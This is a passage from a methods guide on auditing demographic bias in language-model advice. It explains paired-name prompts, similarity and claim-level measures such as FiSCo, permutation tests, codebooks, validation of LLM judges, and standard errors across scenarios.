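The 20 prompts form 10 pairs, and the two prompts in each pair differ only in the name, so each scenario yields 10 estimates of the gap. If the model recommends a lower salary for the woman in nearly all the pairs, and the pattern holds across scenarios, wording is an unlikely explanation, even if rewording the prompts changes both salaries by more than the gap. If the gap appears only when users ask for a draft email, the auditor should report it as a bias in drafting emails, not in salary advice generally.

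## Comparing long answers by their content

Researchers compare long answers either by calculating how similar two answers are as a whole or by recording specific content in each one.

### What simple measures miss

Suppose a model gives advice on the $85,000 offer. It tells Emily, "Thank them for the offer, then ask for $88,000 and one remote day a week." It tells Greg, "Thank them for the offer, then ask for $98,000 and a grant of company shares." Both answers are polite, but the model advises Greg to ask for $10,000 more.

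| Measure | What it captures | Result for these answers |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of words | 15 each |
| Sentiment | How positive the wording is | Little or no difference |
| Toxicity | Insults, threats and other offensive language | None in either |
| Regard | How favorably a text portrays a person | No clear difference |
| Word overlap | Share of all distinct words that appear in both | 9 of 19, or 0.47 |
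| Embedding similarity | How close the texts' numerical representations are | Probably high |

Word overlap can even rate different advice as more similar than the same advice reworded. "Express gratitude, then request $98,000 plus some equity in the firm" rewords Greg's advice, but it shares only 3 of 22 distinct words with his answer, an overlap of 0.14. Greg's answer has a higher overlap with Emily's. In a small demonstration in *SCOPE* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash answered paired questions that mentioned different racial groups. The paired answers had a similar overall narrative but only modest word overlap. That overlap means little without resampling, which would show how much answers to the same question vary.

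Embeddings handle rewording better but are poor at numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question had two answers that differed only in the figure, such as 20% and 5%. The correct answer's embedding was closer to the question's in 54% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. With four-digit whole numbers, accuracy was no better than chance. They did not test five-digit salaries, but an auditor should not rely on embeddings to detect a salary gap.

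In an example from Xu and colleagues, one text describes an engineer pursuing a master's degree in computer science, and the other describes an engineer pursuing one in engineering management, which could lead to a more senior role. BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words, gave this pair a similarity of 0.95, but only 0.89 to two texts that made the same point in different words. Five other measures also wrongly rated the first pair as more similar.

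Simple measures are still worth running because they take almost no effort. A consistent gap in length may mean that one group gets fewer suggestions, and a toxicity score could detect a rare insult.

### Comparing answers claim by claim

Xu and colleagues designed FiSCo to detect a single divergent recommendation in otherwise similar answers. It has four steps:

1. Split: a language model breaks each answer into separate claims, such as "ask for $98,000".
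2. Check: the model labels each claim according to whether the other answer supports it, contradicts it or does neither. It does this for the claims in both answers.
3. Score: a formula turns the labels into a similarity between 0 and 1.
4. Compare: a statistical test checks whether the average similarity between groups differs from the average within groups.

The formula is:

similarity = (αE + βN + γC) ÷ (E + N + C)

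E is the number of supported claims, C the number of contradicted claims and N the number that are neither. The weights α, β and γ determine how much each type counts. Xu and colleagues set α to 1 and β and γ to 0, so the similarity is the share of claims that the other answer supports.

Suppose Emily's full answer contains four claims and Greg's contains five:

| Claim | Who receives it | Does the other answer support it? |
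|---|---|---|
| Thank the employer | Both | Yes, in both directions |
| Mention your eight years of experience | Both | Yes, in both directions |
| Get the final terms in writing | Both | Yes, in both directions |
| Ask for $88,000 | Emily | No, contradicted |
| Ask for $98,000 | Greg | No, contradicted |
| Ask for company shares | Greg | No, neither |

Six of the nine claims have support, so the similarity is 6 ÷ 9 = 0.67. For less sensitive uses, Xu and colleagues suggest setting β to 1 as well. The similarity would then be 7 ÷ 9 = 0.78, and leaving the shares out of Emily's answer would not count as a difference.

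Every claim has equal weight, so the salary figure counts no more than the thank-you. If both answers also included the same ten routine tips, the similarity would rise to 26 ÷ 29 = 0.90, although the salary gap would be unchanged. Different names can lower the similarity even when the advice is the same, because "Emily should ask for shares" does not support "Greg should ask for shares". Auditors should therefore mask names and pronouns here too.

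In the example of the two engineers, FiSCo's similarity was 0.27, far below BERTScore's 0.95. Part of that gap may reflect their different fields, software and mechanical engineering. In a larger test, human raters judged which of two answers was closer in meaning to a third. FiSCo's similarity matched their choice 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the best embedding method. The raters often disagreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.395 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Xu and colleagues dropped cases that stayed unresolved after three rounds, so the 80% applies only to the clearer cases.

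They also tested the whole method on answers with known labels. For each question, GPT-4o wrote two sets of ten answers for one persona and a third set for another. FiSCo's results on which sets differed matched the labels 70% of the time, compared with 67% for the best alternative. But the personas differed in more than their demographic group. For one career question, the woman was a recent graduate and the man had more than ten years of experience. A good adviser would give them different advice whatever their gender, so the 70% measures how well FiSCo detects differences in advice rather than gender bias.

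The scores also depend on which language model checks the claims. When Xu and colleagues tried three other models, the new similarity scores had rank correlations of only 0.50 to 0.57 with the original scores.

Applied to nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, FiSCo flagged 5% to 37% of questions as biased, depending on the model and the attribute. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

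### Testing the gap between groups

With ten answers per group, comparing each of Emily's answers with each of Greg's gives 100 similarities between groups. Comparing answers within each group gives 45 more per group, or 90 in total. FiSCo compares the two averages with Welch's t-test, which assumes that all 190 similarities are independent, but they come from only 20 answers, and each answer appears in 19 of them. Welch's test is better suited to data in which each text contributes one number. For example, *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) uses it to compare the formality of messages that models wrote for men and women.

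FiSCo's p-values were unreliable. When Xu and colleagues compared two sets of answers for the same persona, FiSCo wrongly found a difference in 33% to 37% of cases, whereas a 5% threshold should produce such false alarms in only about 5%. False alarms at the observed rate could account for nearly all of the bias FiSCo reported in the nine models.

The overlap between similarities may not be the main cause. If one answer is equally unlike all the others, it lowers 10 of the 100 similarities between groups and 9 of the 90 within groups, so both averages fall by the same amount. Another possible cause is that the answers in each set were not independent, for example if GPT-4o wrote all ten in one response.

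A permutation test, the shuffling method that Rauba and colleagues use, does not require independent similarities. If the name has no effect, Emily's and Greg's answers are interchangeable, and the real division into two groups should not produce an unusually large gap compared with other possible divisions. With four answers per name, the test works as follows:

1. Measure: calculate the average similarity within groups minus the average between groups. Eight answers form 28 pairs, of which 12 are within groups and 16 are between them.
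2. Relabel: choose any four of the eight answers to count as Emily's, and recalculate the gap from the same 28 similarities. There are 70 ways to do this, including the real one.
3. Count: the p-value is the share of the 70 divisions with a gap at least as large as the real one.

Exchanging the two names does not change the gap, so each division has a counterpart with the same gap. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.029, which occurs when the real division has the largest gap. If another division has a larger gap, the p-value is at least 4/70, or about 0.057, which is above the usual 5% threshold. With three answers per name, the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, so the test could never find a significant difference at that threshold.

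*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared demographic bias in four Western and four Chinese image generators. It found no significant difference between the two groups, but a test this small could easily miss one.

With ten answers per name there are 184,756 possible divisions, so auditors usually try a random sample of them:

p = (1 + shuffles with a gap at least as large) ÷ (1 + all shuffles)

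If 12 of 999 shuffles match or exceed the real gap, p = (12 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1) = 0.013. The auditor has to shuffle whole answers. Shuffling the similarity scores would not be valid because the scores are correlated, as Rauba and colleagues explain. The test needs no further model calls, but it assumes that the answers are separate draws, which they would not be if a model had written all ten in one response.

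*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes a similar test for deciding whether two collections of machine-generated works are distinct under intellectual property law. Its statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, adds the average similarity within one collection to the average within the other, then subtracts twice the average similarity between them. With groups of equal size, this is twice the gap used above. An auditor could therefore keep FiSCo's similarities and replace only the t-test.

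Researchers have used permutation tests on several other kinds of model output. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) shuffled demographic labels 10,000 times to check whether models portrayed individuals as closer to their group's average than they really were. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) shuffled answers to different versions of a puzzle and corrected for 320 comparisons.

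Rauba and colleagues came closer to auditing advice. They asked models for heart-disease recommendations and varied some details that should affect the answer, such as cholesterol level, and others that should not, such as the patient's name. They calculated how often their test detected each type of change, but did not compare demographic groups. None of these studies tested whether long advice differs with the user's demographic group.

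### Coding specific content

A significant result from the permutation test could mean that Greg gets a higher salary figure, or only that Emily's answers contain more headings. To find out which, coders record specific features of each answer. They follow a codebook, which lists the features (called codes) and gives a rule for recording each. The table shows a possible codebook for the job-offer request.

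| Code | Rule | Case the rule must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended figure | Record the salary the answer tells the user to request | A range, such as $90,000 to $98,000 |
| Items advised | Mark each term the answer tells the user to ask for | "Don't bring up shares yet" |
| Referral to a professional | Mark if the answer encourages the user to involve one | "Talk to a mentor" |
| Warmth | Mark if the answer congratulates or reassures the user | Friendly phrases in a draft email to the employer |
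| Hedging | Mark if the answer qualifies its main recommendation | "Could" in a draft email |
| Refusal | Mark if the answer declines all or part of the request | General tips but no salary figure |

(Audits of hiring advice often use longer lists of negotiation terms, and audits of mental-health advice may replace the warmth code with an empathy scale.)

Using one code for different kinds of advice can hide important differences between answers. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) has separate codes for encouraging the user to seek support and for naming a specific resource, such as a crisis line. If a model told a user named Emily to talk to someone and gave a user named Greg a phone number, both answers would get the same code in a codebook with only one code for referrals.

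Word lists are a cheap alternative to coders for features such as hedging. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* measures hedging with a list of 18 markers, such as "might" and "perhaps". The list would separate "You should take the lead on visible projects" from "You might consider, if appropriate, taking on additional responsibilities", but it would not show that the first is also more likely to get the user noticed. It would also count the "could" in a draft email containing the line "Could you raise the salary to $98,000?", which is not hedged advice.

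In that audit, neither model refused any request, but GPT-4 hedged more with younger US-born men than with older US-born women, averaging 0.73 and 0.40 (p = 0.012). The researchers describe these figures as rates per 100 words. But all the published averages are multiples of 1/30, and there were 30 answers per group, so they are probably counts per answer. The gap would then be ten hedging words in total across 30 answers per group. With 28 comparisons per measure for each model and no correction for multiple testing, the difference could also be due to chance.

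### Building and checking a codebook

Researchers usually begin by reading some of the texts. For *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), one researcher read 20 conversations about donating money and drafted the codes. A research assistant and a language model then separately coded 10% of the conversations, and the team dropped five codes with a kappa below 0.60. Dropping codes with low agreement makes the remaining data more reliable, but it may remove the feature most worth measuring, because people agree more easily on a dollar figure than on warmth.

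Rewriting the coding rule is often better. After the first round of coding, Flathers and colleagues changed their definition of advising the reader to consult a professional. Coders rechecked their first 25 answers under the new rule before coding another 50. They were also told to ignore their own clinical opinions and not to discuss answers with each other until everyone had finished.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, measured how much a clearer codebook can help. They used Krippendorff's alpha:

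α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Rewriting one political science codebook with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases raised agreement among three people from about 0.27 to 0.64. Agreement between people and most of the recent language models also rose, but two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

The same amount of disagreement lowers alpha more when a code is rare. Suppose two coders disagree on 10 of 100 answers. If each marks half of the answers as hedged, chance alone would produce about 50% disagreement, and alpha is 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. If each marks only 10% as refusals, chance alone would produce 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% disagreement, and alpha falls to about 0.44. Auditors should therefore report alpha separately for each code, along with how often the code occurs.

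A codebook may also depend on knowledge that its authors never wrote down. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, cite one for statements about European summits. Its original team reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders using the published text reached only about 0.43. A language model used as a coder also has only the text. Tai and Li recommend reading five to ten of the cases behind each common error and deciding which of four causes applies:

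- The coder ignored a clear rule.
- The reference label, the supposedly correct answer, is wrong or inconsistent.
- The rule is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory.
- The case requires a new decision about what the code should mean.

They revise the codebook only when the same unclear rule explains most of the cases, then test the new version on previously unused texts. In both codebooks they examined, the revisions reduced the targeted errors. They also replace code names with labels such as L001. If this changes a model's accuracy, its coding depends partly on the names and not only on the definitions.

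A simulation in *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) shows that an incomplete codebook biases the results even when the model's coding errors approach zero. In a salary audit, for example, a codebook that covered only base pay would miss the difference if the audited model recommended the same salary to both users but a signing bonus only to Greg.

Some answers remain ambiguous under any rule. Nakamura and colleagues suggest calculating the result twice, first counting every ambiguous text as a no and then as a yes. Suppose Emily and Greg each get 100 answers, of which 10 are ambiguous, and 30 of Emily's and 20 of Greg's are clearly hedged. Emily's rate is between 30% and 40% and Greg's is between 20% and 30%, so the gap could be from zero to 20 percentage points.

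### Choosing a method

Coding each answer's content gives results that readers can interpret, such as a salary gap of $4,000 or a referral rate that is 10 percentage points lower for one group, but it misses anything the codebook leaves out. Similarity scores can reveal such differences, but a dangerous omission may lower the score no more than a harmless extra tip does.

Demir and colleagues have language models make four broad ratings: whether the core advice stays the same, whether the answer assumes equal ability, whether the tone is consistent, and whether the answer comments unnecessarily on the user's group. These ratings cover more than a list of negotiation terms and are easier to interpret than a single similarity score, but each requires more judgment than recording a figure.

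An auditor with enough answers can use both methods by dividing the scenarios in half. In the first half, the auditor reads the least similar pairs of answers and writes codes for the differences that seem important. Coders then apply these codes to the answers in the second half, with names and pronouns removed so that they cannot tell whether an answer was for Emily or Greg. The split keeps the auditor from testing the codes on the answers used to write them.

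## Using models and people to judge bias

Deciding whether an answer patronizes someone takes much more judgment than recording a salary figure. Auditors often give this work to a model judge and have people check a sample, because few can pay people to read tens of thousands of answers.

### Rating answers alone or in pairs

An auditor can show the judge one answer at a time and ask for a score, or show it Emily's and Greg's answers side by side and ask how they differ. Separate scores work well for overall quality, and the auditor can average them over any number of groups. But a judge that sees only Emily's answer will miss that Greg's also recommended company shares. Scores also tend to be coarse. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to rate writing from 0 to 10 with one decimal place, and 76% of its ratings were one of three values. A small difference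 between groups would only slightly change how often each value came up.

A side-by-side comparison makes an omission easy to spot, but the judge may favor one answer for reasons unrelated to the advice. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers that deserved a tie. Four strongly preferred text with formatting such as headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of verdicts favoring the formatted answer was 76 percentage points higher than the share favoring the plain one. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted answer only 57% of the time on average. Llama 3.3 favored longer answers by 44 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored shorter ones by 12.

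Soumik found that the order of the answers had almost no effect, but tested this on pairs of identical answers, where a tie is easy to recognize. Eloundou and colleagues had a judge compare answers that differed, and found a strong preference for one position.

These preferences matter if the audited model formats its answers differently for each group. If Greg's answers have more bullet points than Emily's, the judge could rate his advice higher because of the layout alone.

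Both designs can also give wrong results if the judge knows whom an answer was for. Popov gave three recent models the same four documents and changed only the label in the filename. Gemini 4 Argon rated one document 0.24 points higher when the filename named Chen instead of Sergey, and another 0.35 points lower. The average difference over all four documents was only 0.05 points, even though the name affected individual ratings. An auditor who left the names on Emily's and Greg's answers could mistake the names' effect on the judge for a difference in the advice.

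Asking the judge for its reasons may not reveal the problem. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that stating an author's age influenced judges' verdicts, but their explanations almost never mentioned it. (Stating the author's gender had no consistent effect.)

### OpenAI's study of user names

Eloundou and colleagues describe their 2024 study as the first large-scale fairness evaluation based on real chats. They tested models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, which are now several generations old. But the study's design addresses most of the errors described above, and OpenAI added internal evaluations based on it.

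The researchers collected 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT Plus subscribers and sorted them into 66 tasks, such as career advice, cover letters and medical advice. About 70% of the prompts they classified fit none of the tasks, so they also drew 100,000 at random from all chats. They had each model answer the same prompt once as if the user had a typical woman's name and once as if the user had a typical man's name. They replayed only the first message of each chat, because a different answer might have changed the user's follow-ups.

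One public prompt was a request for 5 simple projects for "ece", which can mean electrical and computer engineering or early childhood education. Eloundou and colleagues found that 95% of ChatGPT's answers to a user named Anthony were about engineering, compared with about half of its answers to Ashley. Changing "5" to "some" in the request removed the difference, so a result from one prompt is weak evidence of a general pattern.

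GPT-4o was the judge. It received the prompt and both answers without the names, and chose one of three verdicts:

- Giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype.
- Giving them the other way round would be a harmful stereotype.
- Neither would be.

In early trials, the researchers told the judge which group each answer was for, and it called nearly every difference a harmful stereotype. It often contradicted itself by doing the same after they swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced the problem. The researchers also replaced user names in the answers with a placeholder. They analyzed refusals separately because the judge tended to report bias whenever a model refused one user but not the other.

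The researchers ran each comparison twice, once in each order, to counter the judge's preference for one position. For each of the three verdicts, they used the lower of the two probabilities, then rescaled the results to add up to 100%. For example, if the judge gives a 60% probability of a stereotype when Emily's answer comes first and 20% when it comes second, the pair gets 20% before rescaling.

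The last safeguard is the net rate, which cancels out chance by subtracting reverse stereotypes from forward ones. Suppose the judge compares 10,000 pairs of answers. In 300 of them (3.0%), Emily's answer stresses flexibility and Greg's stresses money. In another 260 (2.6%), the same two kinds of answer go to the opposite people. The net rate is:

3.0% − 2.6% = 0.4%

Reporting only the 3.0% would exaggerate the bias more than sevenfold. The 0.4% is also uncertain, because chance alone would split 560 flagged pairs at least this unevenly about 9% of the time. In the real data for GPT-4o mini, reverse stereotypes were only about a tenth as common as forward ones, so chance explained little of what the judge flagged.

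The net rates for gender were below 0.1% on random prompts and highest for open-ended writing such as stories. Every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed below 1% on every task. GPT-4o mini's rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats rather than from a profile the user had written.

The researchers also tested four models before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers. On 19 tasks, the finished models had net rates roughly 3 to 12 times lower than the unfinished versions. When a user asked "What is 44:4", the unfinished GPT-4o mini brought up infants if the user was named Melissa and chromosomes if the user was named Anthony. The finished model answered 11 for both names.

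### How well the judge matched people

To check the judge, Eloundou and colleagues selected about 50 pairs of answers for each comparison and had 40 people rate each pair, 20 from each group. The table shows the correlation between the average human rating and the ratings from GPT-4o and three alternative judges.

| Judge | Women and men | Asian and White | Black and White | Hispanic and White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
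| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Agreement between model and human judgments was strong for gender and weaker for race. The researchers conclude that model judges from other companies did not agree with people substantially better than GPT-4o did. On the Hispanic and White comparison, however, the largest Llama model's correlation with human judgments was twice GPT-4o's, although 43 pairs are too few to be sure of the difference.

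These correlations probably overstate how well the judge works on ordinary answers. The researchers chose pairs from across the whole range of ratings, including extreme ones, which are easier to rank than pairs that barely differ. GPT-4o and people disagreed, for example, about two similar biographies of a book lover, one with "her" and one with "he". On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o rated the pair 0.94 for harmful stereotyping, while people's ratings averaged 0.10.

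The net rates for race were generally lower than those for gender. Travel was an exception, mainly because models sometimes matched restaurants to the user's name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, suggested Asian fusion food to a user named Quynh. The weaker agreement makes the rates for race less reliable than those for gender.

### Differences that appear only in aggregate

Some differences are too slight to notice in any one pair. Eloundou and colleagues used GPT-4o to find and name them in four steps:

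1. Brainstorm: the judge reads seven prompts at a time, with answers labeled only A and B, and lists recurring differences in at most six words each.
2. Consolidate: it turns the list into questions, such as which response uses simpler language, and removes duplicates.
3. Label: it answers every question for every pair of answers, in both orders.
4. Select: the researchers keep the differences that remain statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

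In career advice from GPT-4o mini, the judge rated the answer given to the woman more personable in 52.1% of pairs and the answer given to the man more detailed in 51.7%, counting ties as half for each. Nobody could detect differences this small from a few examples, but with up to 20,000 prompts per task, a two-point departure from 50% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers call these results a proof of concept, because the judge was more sensitive than people to small differences. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.67 for technical terminology and 0.48 for simple language. The method also finds harmless differences, such as women getting more stories with female main characters. It is most useful for suggesting codes that people can define and check on new answers.

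### Essays on mirrored claims

Jeung, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text*, rated each answer separately. In their test, LTF-TEST, they prompt a model to write an essay on why one group is better than another at something, such as why women are better leaders than men, and then to write the same essay with the groups reversed. The 11,948 prompts cover 14 topics and ten attributes, including race, religion, age and disability.

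The judge scores each essay's introduction, reasons and conclusion. A score of 2 means that the text strongly favors the group the prompt calls better, 1 means that it does so moderately, and 0 means that it is balanced. An essay that argues for the other group instead gets −1. Jeung and colleagues subtract one average score from the other:

favoritism toward women = F(women, men) − F(men, women)

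F(women, men) is the average score of essays on why women are better, and F(men, women) is the average score of essays on why men are better. Subtracting the second from the first gives 1.73 − 1.35 = 0.38 for GPT-4o. A model that argues for whatever the user asks will have two high scores, but the subtraction removes the effect of that tendency and leaves the difference between the groups.

All five models favored women on this measure. Telling GPT-4o not to rely on stereotypes lowered its scores for both women and men, but it lowered the men's score more, so the gap grew to 0.59 (1.41 for women and 0.82 for men).

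Two researchers scored 2,384 samples by hand and settled disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o, used as a judge, matched 93.3% of their scores. A small Llama 3 model, which the team trained on GPT-4o's ratings and used for the published results, matched 90.6%. Agreement between people was 91.7%. These percentages include agreement by chance, and two researchers cannot represent all the groups in the test.

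LTF-TEST has two other weaknesses as a measure of bias. The first is that its judge can see the group names. If the judge is more likely to call praise of men biased than the same praise of women, the men's essays will get higher bias scores, and subtraction will not correct the error. An auditor could check for this by replacing the names with "group A" and "group B" in a sample of essays. The second weakness is that a refusal scores 0, the same as a balanced essay. Llama 3 refused most of the questions about sexual orientation, so its low scores there are not evidence that it would write fairly about the subject.

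Few people seeking advice would ask for an essay on why men are better than women, so an auditor could adapt the method by posing as a hiring manager and asking why Emily is a stronger candidate than Greg. The auditor would then swap the names on their résumés and ask why Greg is the stronger candidate.

### When two judges reach opposite conclusions

The main results of both studies depend on a single judge. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) varied both the judge and the model giving advice in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results*. They collected 29,256 answers to questions from simulated mental-health patients. Three small open models then judged whether each answer recommended managing symptoms at home, visiting a clinic, or getting a test or specialist referral.

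The judges' average kappa was 0.118, little better than chance. The Llama judge found both advice to manage at home and advice to visit a clinic in nearly every answer, while the other two were stricter. On tests and referrals, Llama and OLMo 2 agreed on about 97.6% of answers, but their kappa was 0 because both found such advice in very few answers and did not agree on which ones.

The choice of judge also reversed the measured effect of the patient's writing style. Two judges labeled the same answers from one model. OLMo 2's labels showed more recommendations to visit a clinic when patients wrote with few details than when they wrote with many, while Qwen2.5's labels showed fewer. Both differences were statistically significant.

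Different definitions could produce such a reversal. Suppose a chatbot gives Emily and Greg 1,000 answers each about poor sleep:

| Advice about seeing a doctor | Greg | Emily |
|---|---|---|
| "See a doctor" | 300 | 200 |
| "See a doctor if it gets worse" | 100 | 400 |
| None | 600 | 400 |

With a strict judge that counts only the first kind of advice, the rate is 30% for Greg and 20% for Emily. With a lenient judge that counts both kinds, it is 40% for Greg and 60% for Emily. Collecting more answers would make both results more significant but would not resolve the conflict between them, because a significance test accounts for chance variation in the answers, not for the judge's definition.

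Liu and colleagues found no significant differences by gender or race in these recommendations, so their clearest example of a reversal concerns writing style. Their judges were also small (7 to 13 billion parameters). In OpenAI's study, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with people far less than the 405-billion-parameter model, so stronger judges might also agree more with each other. The researchers recommend using several judges and publishing how often they agree.

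### Validating a judge

Before using a model to judge thousands of answers about the $85,000 job offer, an auditor could test it in five steps:

1. Blind the cue: replace names and pronouns with placeholders, and remove headings and bullet points after recording them separately. Blinding has a cost, because a judge that does not know the user's sex cannot tell whether a pregnancy warning was relevant. Questions about justified differences need a second review with the cue restored.
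2. Swap the order: compare each pair twice and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. In Soumik's tests, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human preferences by 4.7 percentage points.
3. Use several judges: choose models from different companies, report each one's result, and reread the answers if the direction of the gap depends on the judge.
4. Plant known biases: start with pairs that give the same advice, then lower the salary or delete the company shares in some of them. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes a similar test with 50 questions, each with one clean answer and 11 containing different biases.
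5. Compare with people: have raters from the affected groups judge a sample under the same blinded conditions.

The planted biases show how to interpret the judge's results. Suppose the judge detects 80% of them but also flags 5% of the unaltered pairs. If 1% of the real pairs are biased against Emily, it will flag:

(0.01 × 80%) + (0.99 × 5%) ≈ 5.8%

Most of these flags are false alarms. If they are equally common in both directions, subtracting reverse stereotypes from forward ones leaves 0.8%, which is close to the true rate. To check that assumption, the auditor should plant as many biases against Greg as against Emily and see whether the judge detects both equally well.

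*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that human raters also have biases and may struggle with long or complex answers. An auditor should therefore measure how well the raters agree with each other as well as with the judge. The sample should include randomly chosen pairs as well as striking ones, and clinicians should be among the raters of mental-health advice. The auditor should also report results separately for each group of raters, because if women find Emily's answers condescending and men do not, an overall average will hide the disagreement.

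## How many scenarios and samples are needed, and how to test the difference

Once a judge or a codebook has turned the answers into numbers, an auditor can calculate the average gap between Emily and Greg. Other scenarios, names, wordings or judges would have produced a somewhat different gap, and so would another set of answers to the same prompts. The auditor has to estimate how much the gap would vary before treating it as evidence of bias.

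### Five sources of variation

Suppose an auditor uses every pair of names and every wording in every scenario, and every judge scores every answer. The variance of the estimated gap is then roughly:

variance = V(scenario) ÷ S + V(names) ÷ N + V(wording) ÷ W + V(judge) ÷ J + V(chance) ÷ T

S, N, W and J are the numbers of scenarios, name pairs, wordings and judges, and T is the total number of answer pairs. V(scenario) measures how much the gap varies from one scenario to another, and the next three terms do the same for names, wordings and judges. V(chance) is the variance of the difference between one answer to Emily and one to Greg when everything else stays the same. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimated gap and the true average. (The formula leaves out combinations, such as a name that matters only in some scenarios.)

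Sending the same two prompts a thousand times increases only the number of answers per prompt (T). If the model favors men in that one scenario, the extra answers measure that scenario's gap more precisely but provide no information about other scenarios. Psychologists use the term "fixed-effect fallacy" for generalizing beyond the scenarios tested without accounting for how much scenarios vary, and *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns of a similar mistake in studies of prompts.

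Demographic gaps can vary greatly between scenarios. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), 11 models classified 15 pairs of emergency calls. Six pairs, which described violence in progress such as a stabbing, showed almost no gap in any model. The other nine produced all the measured bias. The audit collected 19,800 classifications, but from only five pairs of calls each for race, gender and religious appearance.

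Scores also vary between judges. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models score simulated mental-health support sessions from 1 to 5. GPT-5.2's sessions averaged 4.51 when Llama 3.3 was the judge and 3.39 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was. This variation affects a demographic gap less, because a judge that is equally harsh on Emily's and Greg's answers lowers both averages by the same amount. A judge that is harsher on one group's answers does distort the gap. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the equivalent point about comparing AI systems, where adding judges reduces this kind of error but adding test questions does not.

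Using every judge on every answer is expensive. Zhu and colleagues found that rotating judges evenly gave more precise scores than picking them at random, at the same cost. In a bias audit, the same judge should score both answers in a pair.

### One gap, two standard errors

Suppose an audit of salary advice has 40 scenarios, with 50 answers for Emily and 50 for Greg in each. On average, the model tells Greg to ask for $1,200 more. Repeated answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of $8,000. If the auditor treats all 2,000 answers per name as independent, the standard error is:

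8,000 × √(1/2,000 + 1/2,000) ≈ $253

The 95% confidence interval runs from about $700 to $1,700, which looks conclusive. But the gap is not the same in every scenario. Suppose the 40 measured gaps have a standard deviation of $4,000. If the auditor treats each scenario's gap as a single observation, the standard error is:

4,000 ÷ √40 ≈ $632

The interval now runs from about −$80 to $2,480, so it includes zero.

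Both calculations are correct, but the $253 applies only to these 40 scenarios. If the auditor collected new answers to the same prompts, the average gap would almost certainly favor Greg again. That is enough for a company that wants to check a fixed list of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this case to a driving test whose questions are published in advance.

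The $632 applies to salary requests of the same kind that the auditor did not test, which are usually what people want to know about. By that standard, the evidence that the model favors men is suggestive but not conclusive. Even this wider interval assumes that the 40 scenarios resemble a random sample of such requests, and it leaves out variation between names because it covers only one pair.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why the smaller figure is misleading as a general estimate: several answers to one question are not independent draws from the wider set of questions. Averaging the answers within each scenario first, as in the second calculation, solves the problem. Clustered standard errors are a more general solution, and also work when scenarios contribute different numbers of answers:

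SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) × Σ (dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄)

Here d is the difference within one pair of answers, d̄ is the average difference and n is the number of pairs. The sum covers every combination of two different pairs from the same scenario, counted in both orders. It is large when differences from the same scenario tend to fall on the same side of the average. Miller found that the adjustment tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

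These methods become unreliable with few scenarios. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 clusters as a standard minimum and says that, with 11 to 20 clusters, the false-alarm rate is 8% to 12% instead of 5%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow with fewer than a few hundred data points. With 40 scenarios, an auditor should at least use the t distribution, as in the interval above, and could check the result with a permutation test that swaps the two names for all of a scenario's responses together.

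### More scenarios or more answers

Squaring the two standard errors shows how much each source adds to the uncertainty. The total variance is 632², or about 400,000. Chance in the answers contributes 253², or about 64,000, and real differences between scenarios contribute the other 336,000. The table shows what other designs would achieve with the same model.

| Scenarios | Answers per name in each | Total answers | Standard error |
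|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 4,000 | $632 |
| 40 | 500 | 40,000 | $585 |
| 400 | 5 | 4,000 | $312 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 4,000 | $266 |

Collecting ten times as many answers to the same prompts would reduce the standard error by only 7%, while spreading the original 4,000 answers over ten times as many scenarios would halve it. The new scenarios have to differ in more than details such as job title, because four hundred copies of one request with different job titles may all produce much the same gap. With only one answer per prompt, the auditor cannot tell chance from real differences between scenarios.

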